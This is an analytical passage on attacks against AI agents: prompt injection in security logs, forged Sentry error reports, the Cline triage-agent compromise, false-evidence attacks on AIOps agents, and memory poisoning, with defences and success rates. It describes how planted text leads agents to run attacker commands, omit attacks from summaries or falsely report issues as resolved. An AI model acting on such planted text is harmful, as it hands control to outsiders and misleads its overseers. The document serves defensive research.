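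They generated 200 log entries per condition, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection or password guessing. To each of the 120 they added planted text in one field that an outsider controls, such as the web address requested or the username tried. The text belonged to one of four classes:

- **Direct override** told the model to disregard its instructions.
- **Persona hijack** claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a security administrator.
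- **Context manipulation** imitated the structure around the entry, for instance by faking the end of the log and adding a verdict.
- **Obfuscation** made an instruction look like encoded data.

OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini then either labelled the entry, summarised it, or recommended a response. An attack succeeded if the model labelled the entry benign, wrote a summary that left out or excused the attack, or recommended doing nothing.

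There were four modes of defence. The naive mode put the log fields straight into the user message. The structured mode wrapped each field in tags and told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. The sanitised mode added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The constrained mode dropped that filter and restricted the output to a few fixed answers.

Direct override never worked on labelling and reached at most 15% elsewhere, and obfuscation never worked at all. The other two classes did much better:

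| Task and planted text | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

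Summaries were the weakest point because they can mislead by leaving the attack out, while a labeling task requires the model to give an explicit verdict. In the naive condition, 96% of attacks succeeded, but none of the summaries contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that looked for that label would have missed every successful attack.

Pandey and Bhujang report that average attack success fell from 26.6% with the naive prompt to 11.8% with constrained output. Half the weight in these averages goes to two classes of attack that barely worked in any mode. Persona hijack and context manipulation together averaged about 50% with the naive prompt and 24% with constrained output, which is a better estimate of what an attacker who avoids the failed methods could expect.

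Adding another defence also didn't always improve protection. Persona hijack succeeded more often on the labelling task with constrained output than with tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having fewer answers to choose from gave the false authority more weight, but they did not test this separately.

An experiment on one small model can show that the route exists, and it offers a reasonable check that the planted text caused the errors. The log entries contained obfuscated text in twelve conditions, and this text never led to a success, so the model could evidently recognise these attacks when the planted text had no effect on it.

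The percentages are weak evidence about other models. In LogJack, the same planted commands produced hijack rates between 0% and 86% depending on the model. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published results, and it predicted a 92% success rate for direct override on naive labelling, but the rate with gpt-4o-mini was 0%. Their log entries came from templates, so the 120 attacks in each condition were less varied than 120 attacks on a real company would be.

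### Error reports that anyone can send

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from software. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code in the page sends Sentry a report, using a key that identifies the project. The key has to be in the page's source, where anyone can read it and use it to send reports. Sentry documents the key as safe to publish because it only permits sending reports, not reading them, which was a sensible design when the people reading the reports were developers.

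Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that read error reports. An attacker copies a website's Sentry key and uses it to submit an invented error. The error's text includes a false "Resolution" section, formatted to look like Sentry's own guidance when Sentry's MCP server returns it. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent reads the report and runs the command in it. The command downloads the attacker's program and starts it with the developer's permissions, which may give the attacker access to cloud keys and private code.

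Tenet claims to have found 2,388 exposed organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that these are organisations with valid keys that accept injected reports. Attackers can therefore plant text in the reports, but Tenet's count doesn't measure whether an agent at each organisation reads them or can run commands, so 2,388 is an upper limit on the number of vulnerable organisations in the sample.

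The claimed success rate of 85% is harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine reports it for the most popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast reports it for Claude Code alone. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't state how many attempts the figure is based on. The figure also can't be compared with LogJack's rates, because the two studies count different things as attempts and successes.

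Tenet also reports that more than 100 agents acted on its injected errors in "controlled testing", with confirmed execution at organisations including a Fortune 500 company. If that is accurate, some of those agents were probably working for real developers, which would make this stronger evidence than a laboratory result.

Tenet has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells protection for AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its commercial launch on 17 June, eight days after the post. Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is the agent's runtime, where its own product works. That goes too far, because a harness that requires approval before running a new command or a sandbox without access to the developer's keys could also stop the attack. The claim that agents cannot tell data from instructions is also too absolute, since by Tenet's own figure about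 one attempt in seven failed.

Infosecurity Magazine adds that agents ran the planted command even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. But in LogJack, telling agents to run no fixes stopped most of them. This is probably because LogJack's instruction ruled out a whole kind of action, while Tenet's left the model to decide which data was untrusted, and the planted text was designed to mislead it about this.

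The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific string. Sentry's position is reasonable, because it can't check whether a crash in a stranger's browser happened, and a stranger can copy any key that a browser can use.

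Besides filtering one string, Sentry could have its MCP server mark which text came from the sender and stop that text from imitating Sentry's own headings. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, tags and a warning stopped most persona hijacks in labelling tasks but were much less effective in summarisation tasks.

In August, Tenet presented a version in which a firewall delivers the planted text. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the steps. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a suspicious request and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent follows the text in the log, points the company's domain at the attacker's server and reports the issue as resolved. According to Tenet, this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If that means ten trials, the true rate could be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

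Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports the claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure appears to be the share that use Cloudflare or Datadog, another monitoring service in the study. A company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the firewall's log and can change the domain's settings.

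### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent developed on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an AI agent to sort new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have used the sorting agent to take over Cline's official releases.

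The answers to the three questions are bad here. Anyone could write an issue title, and the triage agent read those titles. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the agent could also run shell commands and write files, neither of which is needed by an agent that only labels issues.

The triage agent did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline, so the attack needed another step. GitHub lets automated jobs keep downloaded components in a cache. Willison (2026) explains that Cline's triage job and its nightly release job used the same name for their caches. An attacker could therefore plant text in an issue to get the triage agent to put altered files in the cache, and the release job would later load them while it held the publishing credentials. Anyone who had listed only the triage agent's own permissions would have missed this, because the agent could also write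 files that a more privileged program would trust.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline did not respond, and someone else found Khan's public test of the attack before Khan published his account, then used the test to steal credentials. Cline removed the triage job but, according to *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*, did not revoke the exposed credential for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version.

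On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed up for about eight hours. Its only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines without asking. Rizwan's *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, traces the flaw to prompt injection in the triage job and finds that the code editor extensions were unaffected. Because Cline investigated an attack on its own system, this is much firmer evidence than a security company's demonstration.

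The damage is less certain. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from a blog post, but the figure is an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, which *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* attributes to the security company StepSecurity. Some downloads may have been automated or repeated, so fewer machines may have been affected. Microsoft noticed only a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The attacker could have chosen a far more harmful program than OpenClaw.

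AI companies have made similar mistakes in their own projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) covers tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for security testing. He planted text for agents to read in repositories run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents ran with configurations those companies supply or recommend.

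Anthropic's agent revealed secrets while running on Claude Code Action, the software that also ran Cline's triage job. In Meged's account, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output because that was the default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they gave an outsider the secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported and paid him for it, and he kept finding ways around the fixes. In Google's case, the harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and Google's advisory gave the flaw the highest possible severity score. Meged considers the actual vulnerability to be the harness's decisions about what to trust, with the planted text merely the means of delivery. He is plainly right about Google's flaw, since ordinary software should enforce a configured restriction whatever the model has read.

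## False evidence that contains no instruction

An outsider can also harm a company through its agents without giving them any instructions. Suppose the help desk's website starts returning errors, and the on-call engineer asks the operations agent to find and fix the cause. In the log, the agent finds a false but plausible explanation that the outsider planted, which blames last week's web server update. The agent therefore restores the old version, which has a known security hole, and the outsider uses the hole to break in. The agent was working on the engineer's task throughout, and it chose the repair because it seemed to solve the problem.

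In a false-evidence attack, the attacker causes a record to mislead the agent about the state of a system, and the agent, still pursuing its proper task, chooses a harmful action as a result. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this adversarial reward-hacking in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies the letter of its objective but not its purpose, and here the attacker plants the shortcut. The term is a little awkward, because the attack targets a model that is already trained and involves no reward, so "false evidence" is a plainer name.

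### Injection, forged records and honest mistakes

False evidence changes what an agent concludes about the system, whereas a prompt injection changes what the agent is trying to do. The two can overlap in practice. The texts that Pasquini and colleagues planted combined a false cause with a recommended repair, and their published example phrases the repair as a command. Their attack therefore differs only in degree from LogJack, where the planted command posed as a known fix. In the pure form of false evidence, the attacker supplies only the false cause and the agent works out the harmful repair on its own. The AIOpsDoom trials, described below, did not include that form.

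The formal definition from Siu and colleagues works poorly for false evidence. Their function $H_a$ evaluates an action against the trajectory, which here includes the planted explanation. If that explanation were true, restoring the old version would serve the user's objective. Only the real condition of the server, $E_t$, shows that it doesn't, and $E_t$ is not an input to the function.

A neighbouring attack forges the source of a statement. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an agent reads into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$, such as the sender field that a mail system fills in, and untrusted data $D_U$, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds $D_A$ to the untrusted part. In an instruction injection, the model responds roughly as if the addition were an instruction:

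$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In their attack, which they call agent data injection, it responds as if the addition were trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

In one demonstration of agent data injection, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. A stranger's comment imitates the layout of the comment list, so the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment from the maintainer and runs the stranger's command. The attack worked against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Some defences held the success rate of instruction injection to 0.7% or less, but agent data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time against them.

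In both equations, the model puts the attacker's text in the wrong category. False evidence can mislead the model without that error, because the model can correctly read the text as part of a log entry and still accept the false explanation.

In classical log forging, an attacker uses line breaks or control characters to create false entries or cut off real ones, often to hide a break-in. Strict formatting can prevent this, but it doesn't stop the false-evidence attack, because the entries in that attack are genuine records of a stranger requesting a page that the server failed to find.

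Ordinary misinformation can have the same effect as an attack. A customer who mistakenly reports that last week's update broke the site may lead the agent to make the same harmful repair that an attacker's false report would cause. The company can't observe the sender's intent, so it needs a defence that works whether or not the sender meant harm.

### The AIOpsDoom trials

AIOps is short for AI for IT operations, the kind of work the operations agent does. Such agents read telemetry, which consists of logs, metrics (measurements over time, such as error counts) and traces (records of a request's path through a system). Pasquini and colleagues built a tool, AIOpsDoom, that automates the attack for someone with no login and no knowledge of the model behind the agent. It has five stages:

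1. **Reconnaissance.** The tool maps the site's public pages and forms and identifies its server software from outside.
2. **Error-inducing requests.** It sends requests that will fail, with the false explanation in fields the application may log.
3. **Tainted telemetry.** The application records some of those fields.
4. **Activation.** The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. If the company runs its agent on a schedule instead, the attacker waits.
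5. **Harmful remediation.** The agent looks for a cause, finds the planted one, and proposes or carries out the repair.

The same requests carry the false explanation and create the fault that it purports to explain.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two types of agent, each running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. In each trial, the attacker tried to get the agent to add a malicious source of software packages, return a program to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. More than 100 errors within a minute triggered the alert.

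| Trials | Average success |
|---|---|
| All 180 | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |
| ReAct | 91% |
| Flash | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Add a malicious package source | 88% |
| Weaken a setting | 88% |
| Return to a vulnerable version | 93% |

The hotel site was the hardest target because outsiders could write only to its traces, which recorded web addresses. Address encoding garbled the planted text, and agents often ignored it. At the shop, the planted text remained readable. Only about 5.5% of the tool's requests left a trace of it, but the agent usually found one among a much larger volume of genuine telemetry.

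GPT-4.1 resisted in about 14 of its 90 trials and GPT-4o in about 4. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model's ability to notice that the entries looked broken and contained out-of-place advice. A comparison of two models from one company is weak evidence that more capable models resist more often in general.

They also replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but kept the same delivery method and a harmful repair. None of these attempts worked, even on the combination that had been easiest to attack. In just over half the runs, the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures. This is good evidence that how the text is presented matters. But the ten phrases were well known and ill-suited to a server log, and many planted instructions in LogJack succeeded, so the comparison doesn't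 show that every planted instruction would fail.

### How far to trust the 90%

A trial counted as a success if another model, o4-mini, judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's goal. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. By the formula applied to LogJack above, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%, although the matching task was fairly easy. The paper's success rates imply 18 failed trials, but its breakdown of failures lists 20, which would put the average success rate at 89%.

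The applications themselves had no faults, so the agents never had to choose between the planted cause and a real malfunction. The telemetry still contained the true explanation, that somebody was flooding the site with bad requests. When the researchers removed the alert and had Flash with GPT-4.1 look for anomalies on a schedule, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials.

No human reviewed the proposed repairs. Where a company requires approval, an engineer might notice the mistake, but the agents made that harder. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the false diagnosis. This correct, non-public detail made the diagnosis more believable. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a similar danger in security investigations, where an analyst may accept fabricated evidence because the system that reports it is usually well grounded.

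Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, called the work an "input integrity attack", a label that also covers many prompt injections. A reader of his post objected that real companies usually normalise telemetry before anyone uses it, and asked how well the attack would work against commercial products. The question is fair, and these trials do not settle it. The hotel site result partly answers it, because encoding there damaged the text and the attack still succeeded in most trials.

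Both models are old, and the rate for current ones is unknown. Reviews from 2026 still rely on the original trials. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats AIOpsDoom as the direct test of manipulated telemetry and notes that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also cites the original attack and defence. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. They compromised Claude Opus 4.8 in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%, but they allowed up to ten attempts per case, and not all of their planted texts were false evidence without instructions.

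Newer models would probably do better against the texts in the AIOpsDoom trials, because those texts looked so out of place. That advantage would shrink if an attacker wrote an explanation that fit in better.

### Could a filter for commands catch it?

Pasquini and colleagues ran three prompt-injection detectors over every line the agents received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. None of the three flagged a clean line. The researchers attribute the misses to the difference in meaning between a false diagnosis and a standard injection. Log formatting may also contribute, because commercial filters missed even literal commands in LogJack's records. Detectors also struggle in other settings where there is an instruction to find. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that they missed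 almost every injected tool output once their thresholds limited false alarms to 1%.

Pure false evidence can be impossible to detect from its text alone. Suppose a log line reports a full disk. On Monday the disk is full, and on Tuesday an attacker has caused the same line to appear while the disk is half empty. A filter that sees only the text must give the same verdict on both days. If both cases are equally common, its error rate is one half under the formula from Pant and colleagues. Better training cannot lower that rate, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

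A rule about what belongs in each field would have caught many of the AIOpsDoom texts, because a username field has no reason to contain repair advice. But an attacker may not need a text field. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives an invented example in which a coding agent chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker submits false failure reports for secure libraries and false success reports for a malicious one, and the agent starts to recommend the malicious one. A filter that looks for commands would miss this attack because the reports contain only success and failure codes.

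Checking evidence against the system itself can expose false reports that a text filter misses. The survey of AIOps research suggests comparing several signals and taking independent measurements. If a log line reports a full disk, the operations agent can measure the disk. This works less well when the attacker has produced a real symptom, such as a high error rate, because a second measurement will confirm it. The agent then has to test the proposed cause, for instance by repeating a failed request on a copy of the site that runs the old version. A repair that seems to work is only weak evidence that the agent found the cause, since the errors also stop when the attacker stops sending requests.

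### Removing what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, filters telemetry before the agent reads it, removing the parts that outsiders can write. It does not try to decide whether a text is true. It can do this because programs usually write log lines from fixed templates. The line for a failed login, for example, has the same wording every time apart from a few values such as the time and the username.

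The company first has to find out which values outsiders control. It runs the attack tool on its own application with a harmless marker string in place of the false explanation, then searches all the telemetry for the marker. For each kind of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a pattern that splits the entry into its parts, and software checks that the pattern works. The parts that held the marker count as untrusted. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

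When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused 50 errors. Human engineers keep access to the original entries. The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded.

AIOpsShield also seemed to impair diagnosis only slightly. With no attack under way, Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 tasks three times each and solved 18 of 36 without the defence and 17 with it. But the tasks covered only two faults, a wrongly configured port and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose both without reading anything a visitor typed. The agent also failed every attempt at five of the 12 tasks, with and without the defence, so those tasks could not have shown whether the defence made diagnosis worse.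 The result supports using AIOpsShield for faults of this sort, but other faults remain untested.

Suppose exports at the bookkeeping company crash whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. With AIOpsShield, the operations agent would see that "Company#7" fails every time and "Company#8" never does, but could not see the apostrophe. A company could pass on safe facts about each value, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation, if it knew in advance which facts would matter.

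In security work, the user-written text is often the evidence itself. A log entry may reveal an SQL injection attempt only through the characters the attacker sent, and replacing them with a label would hide the attack from the model. Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend recording each field's origin, escaping raw content, and requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work in security operations too, and it probably does, but their defence works much less well there. The problem is even clearer with a help desk ticket, which leaves nothing to act on once the customer's words are removed. Perhaps for this reason, Choi and colleagues list a large loss of usefulness as the drawback of sanitisation. They studied agents that read web pages and discussions of code, where outsiders write most of the useful content.

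AIOpsShield also depends on finding every place where outsiders can write. A new version of the application may log something the old one didn't, so the company would have to repeat the search. Outsiders also influence the number and timing of log entries, which is another reason the claim that the defence prevents any attack based on adversarial input is too strong.

### A log entry that is true

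Suppose the bookkeeping company installs a security update that breaks exports in one date format, which almost no customer uses. A stranger with a trial account discovers this and requests several hundred exports in that format. The log records several hundred failures, all since the update. Every entry is accurate and none contains advice. The operations agent concludes that the update has broken exports for customers generally and removes it.

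This meets the definition, because the stranger caused the records to mislead the agent about the state of the system. A definition that required a false statement would exclude it. If half the customers really do use the old format, the agent's conclusion is correct, and a stranger who draws attention to the fault has deceived nobody, even if the stranger hoped the company would remove the update. The weakness in that case is a policy that lets an agent remove security updates on its own.

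Current agents have trouble with evidence that is true but irrelevant. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 faults to diagnose and repair on live test systems, with three runs per fault. Some runs included brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as dropped network packets. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents, but the disturbances lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnosis. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 70.0% to 59.3%. The agents pursued the first plausible anomaly they found. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance.

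Successful repairs fell less than correct diagnoses for most of the agents, because an agent that sees the fault persist can try something else. Trying again would come too late at the bookkeeping company, because removing the update immediately reopens the security hole.

AIOpsShield has no false text to remove here, but its consistent labels would let the agent see that one account sent nearly all the failed requests. The paper with the software-library example recommends checking whether a single source accounts for a disproportionate share of the failures. A stranger could evade this check by spreading the requests across a few hundred trial accounts.

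## Poisoned memory and shared context

In most of the attacks described so far, an agent reads an outsider's text and acts on it within the same task. If the agent also saves the text, the attack can continue after the task ends. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on, even when the email is no longer in its context.

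Context poisoning means placing false or hostile content in an agent's memory, a retrieval database or another shared store so that it affects later tasks or other users. The content takes effect when the agent retrieves it for a later request, perhaps weeks after the attacker has gone. The person making that request may never have dealt with the attacker.

In the formula for one step of the agent loop, a single injection comes in through the trajectory, while a poisoned entry comes in through the memory $M$. Yang and colleagues describe how memory carries over from one session to the next. With $s$ as the number of the session, their description is

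$$M_s = U(M_{s-1}, \tau_s), \qquad c_s = \rho(M_{s-1}, x_s)$$

$U$ saves the finished session $\tau_s$ to memory, and may summarise it or merge it with older entries. $\rho$ selects the saved entries $c_s$ that the harness adds to a new request $x_s$. An attacker who plants text once and never returns can affect later sessions only if the text survives $U$ and $\rho$ then selects it.

### Four places where text persists

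| Store | How text gets in | How an agent gets it back | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation memory | Memory software saves facts, summaries or whole exchanges after a task | A search for entries similar to the new request | Usually one user, unless the company pools its users' memories |
| Retrieval database | Staff or programs load documents such as manuals, web pages and old tickets | The same kind of search | Everyone whose agent searches the database |
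| Instruction file | A person or an agent edits a file in a project folder | The harness loads the whole file when a run starts | Everyone who runs an agent in that folder |
| Shared workspace | Several agents write notes, files or task lists | An agent opens them in the course of its work | Every agent that uses the workspace, and its users |

An instruction file is the most dangerous of these to lose control of, because it reaches the model on every run, whatever the user asks. The harness may also give it a high rank, as Kimi and OpenCode do with AGENTS.md. (Saved goals and scheduled tasks can also gain rank, when they return as user messages.)

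These types of store overlap. The help desk's case notes are a shared workspace, but they work like conversation memory if the triage agent finds them by searching. Letta, one of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, always keeps a small core of memory in the context, so text that gets into the core works much like an instruction file.

### How a planted entry wins a search

To search a store by meaning, software first turns each text into a vector. It does this with an embedding model, which gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, describe the usual arrangement for agents, in which the same model converts the request $q$ and the stored entries $k$. The software then recalls the few entries with the highest cosine similarity to the request:

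$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the first number measure how much a text is about faults and the second how much it is about invoices. An engineer asks why invoice exports are failing, and the vector for this question is (4, 3). The store has three entries:

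| Entry | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine note on reissuing an invoice after a payment error | (5, 12) | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| Genuine note on which customers want paper invoices | (0, 1) | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Planted note with false advice on failed invoice exports | (12, 5) | 63/65 = 0.97 |

If the software retrieves only one entry, it retrieves the planted one. The calculation used to choose entries does not depend on who wrote them or whether they are true.

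The triage agent's note from the bakery owner's ticket recommends checking the temporary disk first when exports fail. If the store also contains this note, with the vector (15, 8), the note's similarity is 84/85, or 0.99, and the planted note drops to second place. An agent that recalls one entry then doesn't get the planted note, and an agent that recalls two gets both pieces of advice. An attacker's chances therefore depend on how many legitimate entries about the same subject the store already has.

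The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question or the embedding model. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, simulated an attacker who estimated similarity with a different embedding model from the one the agents used, and who used a public collection of emails to represent typical subjects. With two of the four language models tested, the agents recalled the planted entry about 94% of the time.

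### AgentPoison and MINJA

AgentPoison, from 2024, assumes an attacker who can add entries directly to the store and get a short trigger phrase into the victim's request. A program searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a separate region, where the planted entries lie. In the example above, the trigger would add a third number that is large in the planted entries and close to zero in the legitimate ones.

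The attack by Chen and colleagues worked with only 20 planted entries among about 23,000 in the memory of a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among 700 records for a health-records agent. (The last share is 0.29%, although the paper's summary gives the figure as less than 0.1%.) On average, all recalled entries were planted in 81.2% of trials, and 62.6% of trials ended in the intended damage, such as a collision. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74%.

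The 62.6% figure may overstate the attack's effect. In one configuration of the health-records agent, the agent took the targeted action in only 7.7% of the cases where it had recalled the planted entries, yet 68.9% of trials counted as damage. Even without an attack, that agent was right only about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues give no damage rate for the unattacked agents, so some of the damage may have been ordinary failure.

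*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker needs neither direct access to the memory store nor a trigger. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under B. The agent follows this explanation in its own reasoning, then saves the question and the reasoning to memory. The attacker repeats the question with less and less of the explanation, and the agent fills in the missing part from its saved records. The last record contains an ordinary question and false reasoning that the agent wrote itself.

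Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. The attacker's questions produced the false reasoning 98.2% of the time. The attack succeeded on 76.8% of later questions about the victim, ranging from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. Average performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 points in health and shopping and by 10 points in the multiple-choice test.

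These agents started with almost empty memories, holding four records or none. Other users asked 30 or 50 questions, none of which concerned the victim. The attacker asked 10 or 15 questions and sent each in four or five shortened forms. Dong and colleagues don't report the share of poisoned records, but if the agents saved every shortened form, the attacker's records outnumbered everyone else's. As the number of other users' questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% in the other two settings the researchers tried.

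### When memory already holds honest records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated MINJA on a health-records agent with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false explanation. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent started with six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, success fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

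With GPT-4o-mini, this looks like the effect of the extra note in the numerical example, because the honest records took places that planted ones would otherwise have filled. Llama still accepted the planted text almost every time but followed the honest examples when it answered. However, the attacker in this test sent only two versions of one question, far less effort than in the original study. The agent also searched by edit distance (the number of letters that must change to turn one text into another) instead of by vector. A few relevant records can therefore defeat a weak attempt, but a persistent attacker might do better.

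Torres and colleagues used a more realistic store. They fed five memory systems a simulated work week of emails, meetings and calendar entries, then had an outsider send one more email or invitation. Across 16 scenarios and four small language models, the systems saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and it later changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail there. This is the kind of false evidence discussed in the previous section, but it lasts longer because it is saved in memory.

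Yang and colleagues tested the largest store. Their agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through a series of AgentDojo tasks in separate sessions that shared one memory. The attacker's text appeared in a single tool result. A later task counts as affected if the agent carries out the attacker's goal during it, and a run counts as affected if it has at least one such task. For some runs, a second model had tuned the text to the memory system by trying out versions on practice tasks. Other runs began with about 48 harmless conversations, or roughly 500 messages, already in memory.

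| Memory system | Later tasks affected, untuned text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Later tasks affected, with history | Runs affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The runs with a history also mixed four kinds of work, such as banking and travel, so the columns differ in more than the size of the memory. But every system also did better with a history than without one in otherwise similar mixed runs. Most of the improvement came from recalling the planted text less often. Memora and A-MEM recalled it in over 30 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when the memory also held old conversations.

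If the attacker needs only one success, the last column matters more than the one before it. With Memora, planted text affected about one in twenty later tasks, but 45% of the runs included at least one affected task. Letta's result of zero is encouraging but uncertain, because the 124 runs were built on only 31 series of tasks. If each series counts as one trial, the upper limit is 11% by the formula used for LogJack.

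With tuned text, the attack also worked more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent first read the text. For A-MEM, the success rate was 44.0% in later tasks and 19.4% in the first session, and the other four systems showed the same pattern. This isn't surprising, since the tuning aimed at later effects, but it means a test that stops after the first session can miss most of the harm. Dash, Ge and colleagues (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026) likewise find that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents which save and recall more readily are easier to exploit.

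### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a stranger writes in a ticket that the help desk no longer checks identity before changing a billing address. The triage agent receives this as a tool result, along with the sender's name. A careful summary would attribute the claim to a customer. If a shorter summary drops the attribution and keeps only the claim that address changes no longer need an identity check, a reader could mistake it for company policy a week later.

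This can happen without an attack on the summariser. The summariser is meant to keep useful facts in few words, so it may cut "a customer claimed". The software also discards the tool label when it writes the new entry. The harness that Yang and colleagues built puts recalled entries directly before the user's next request, so the stranger's claim ends up next to the clerk's own words. A claim can also lose its source within one long task if the harness replaces the full conversation with a summary.

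A filter applied later to the memory entry alone can't distinguish a manager's announcement from a stranger's claim, because both may have produced the same words.

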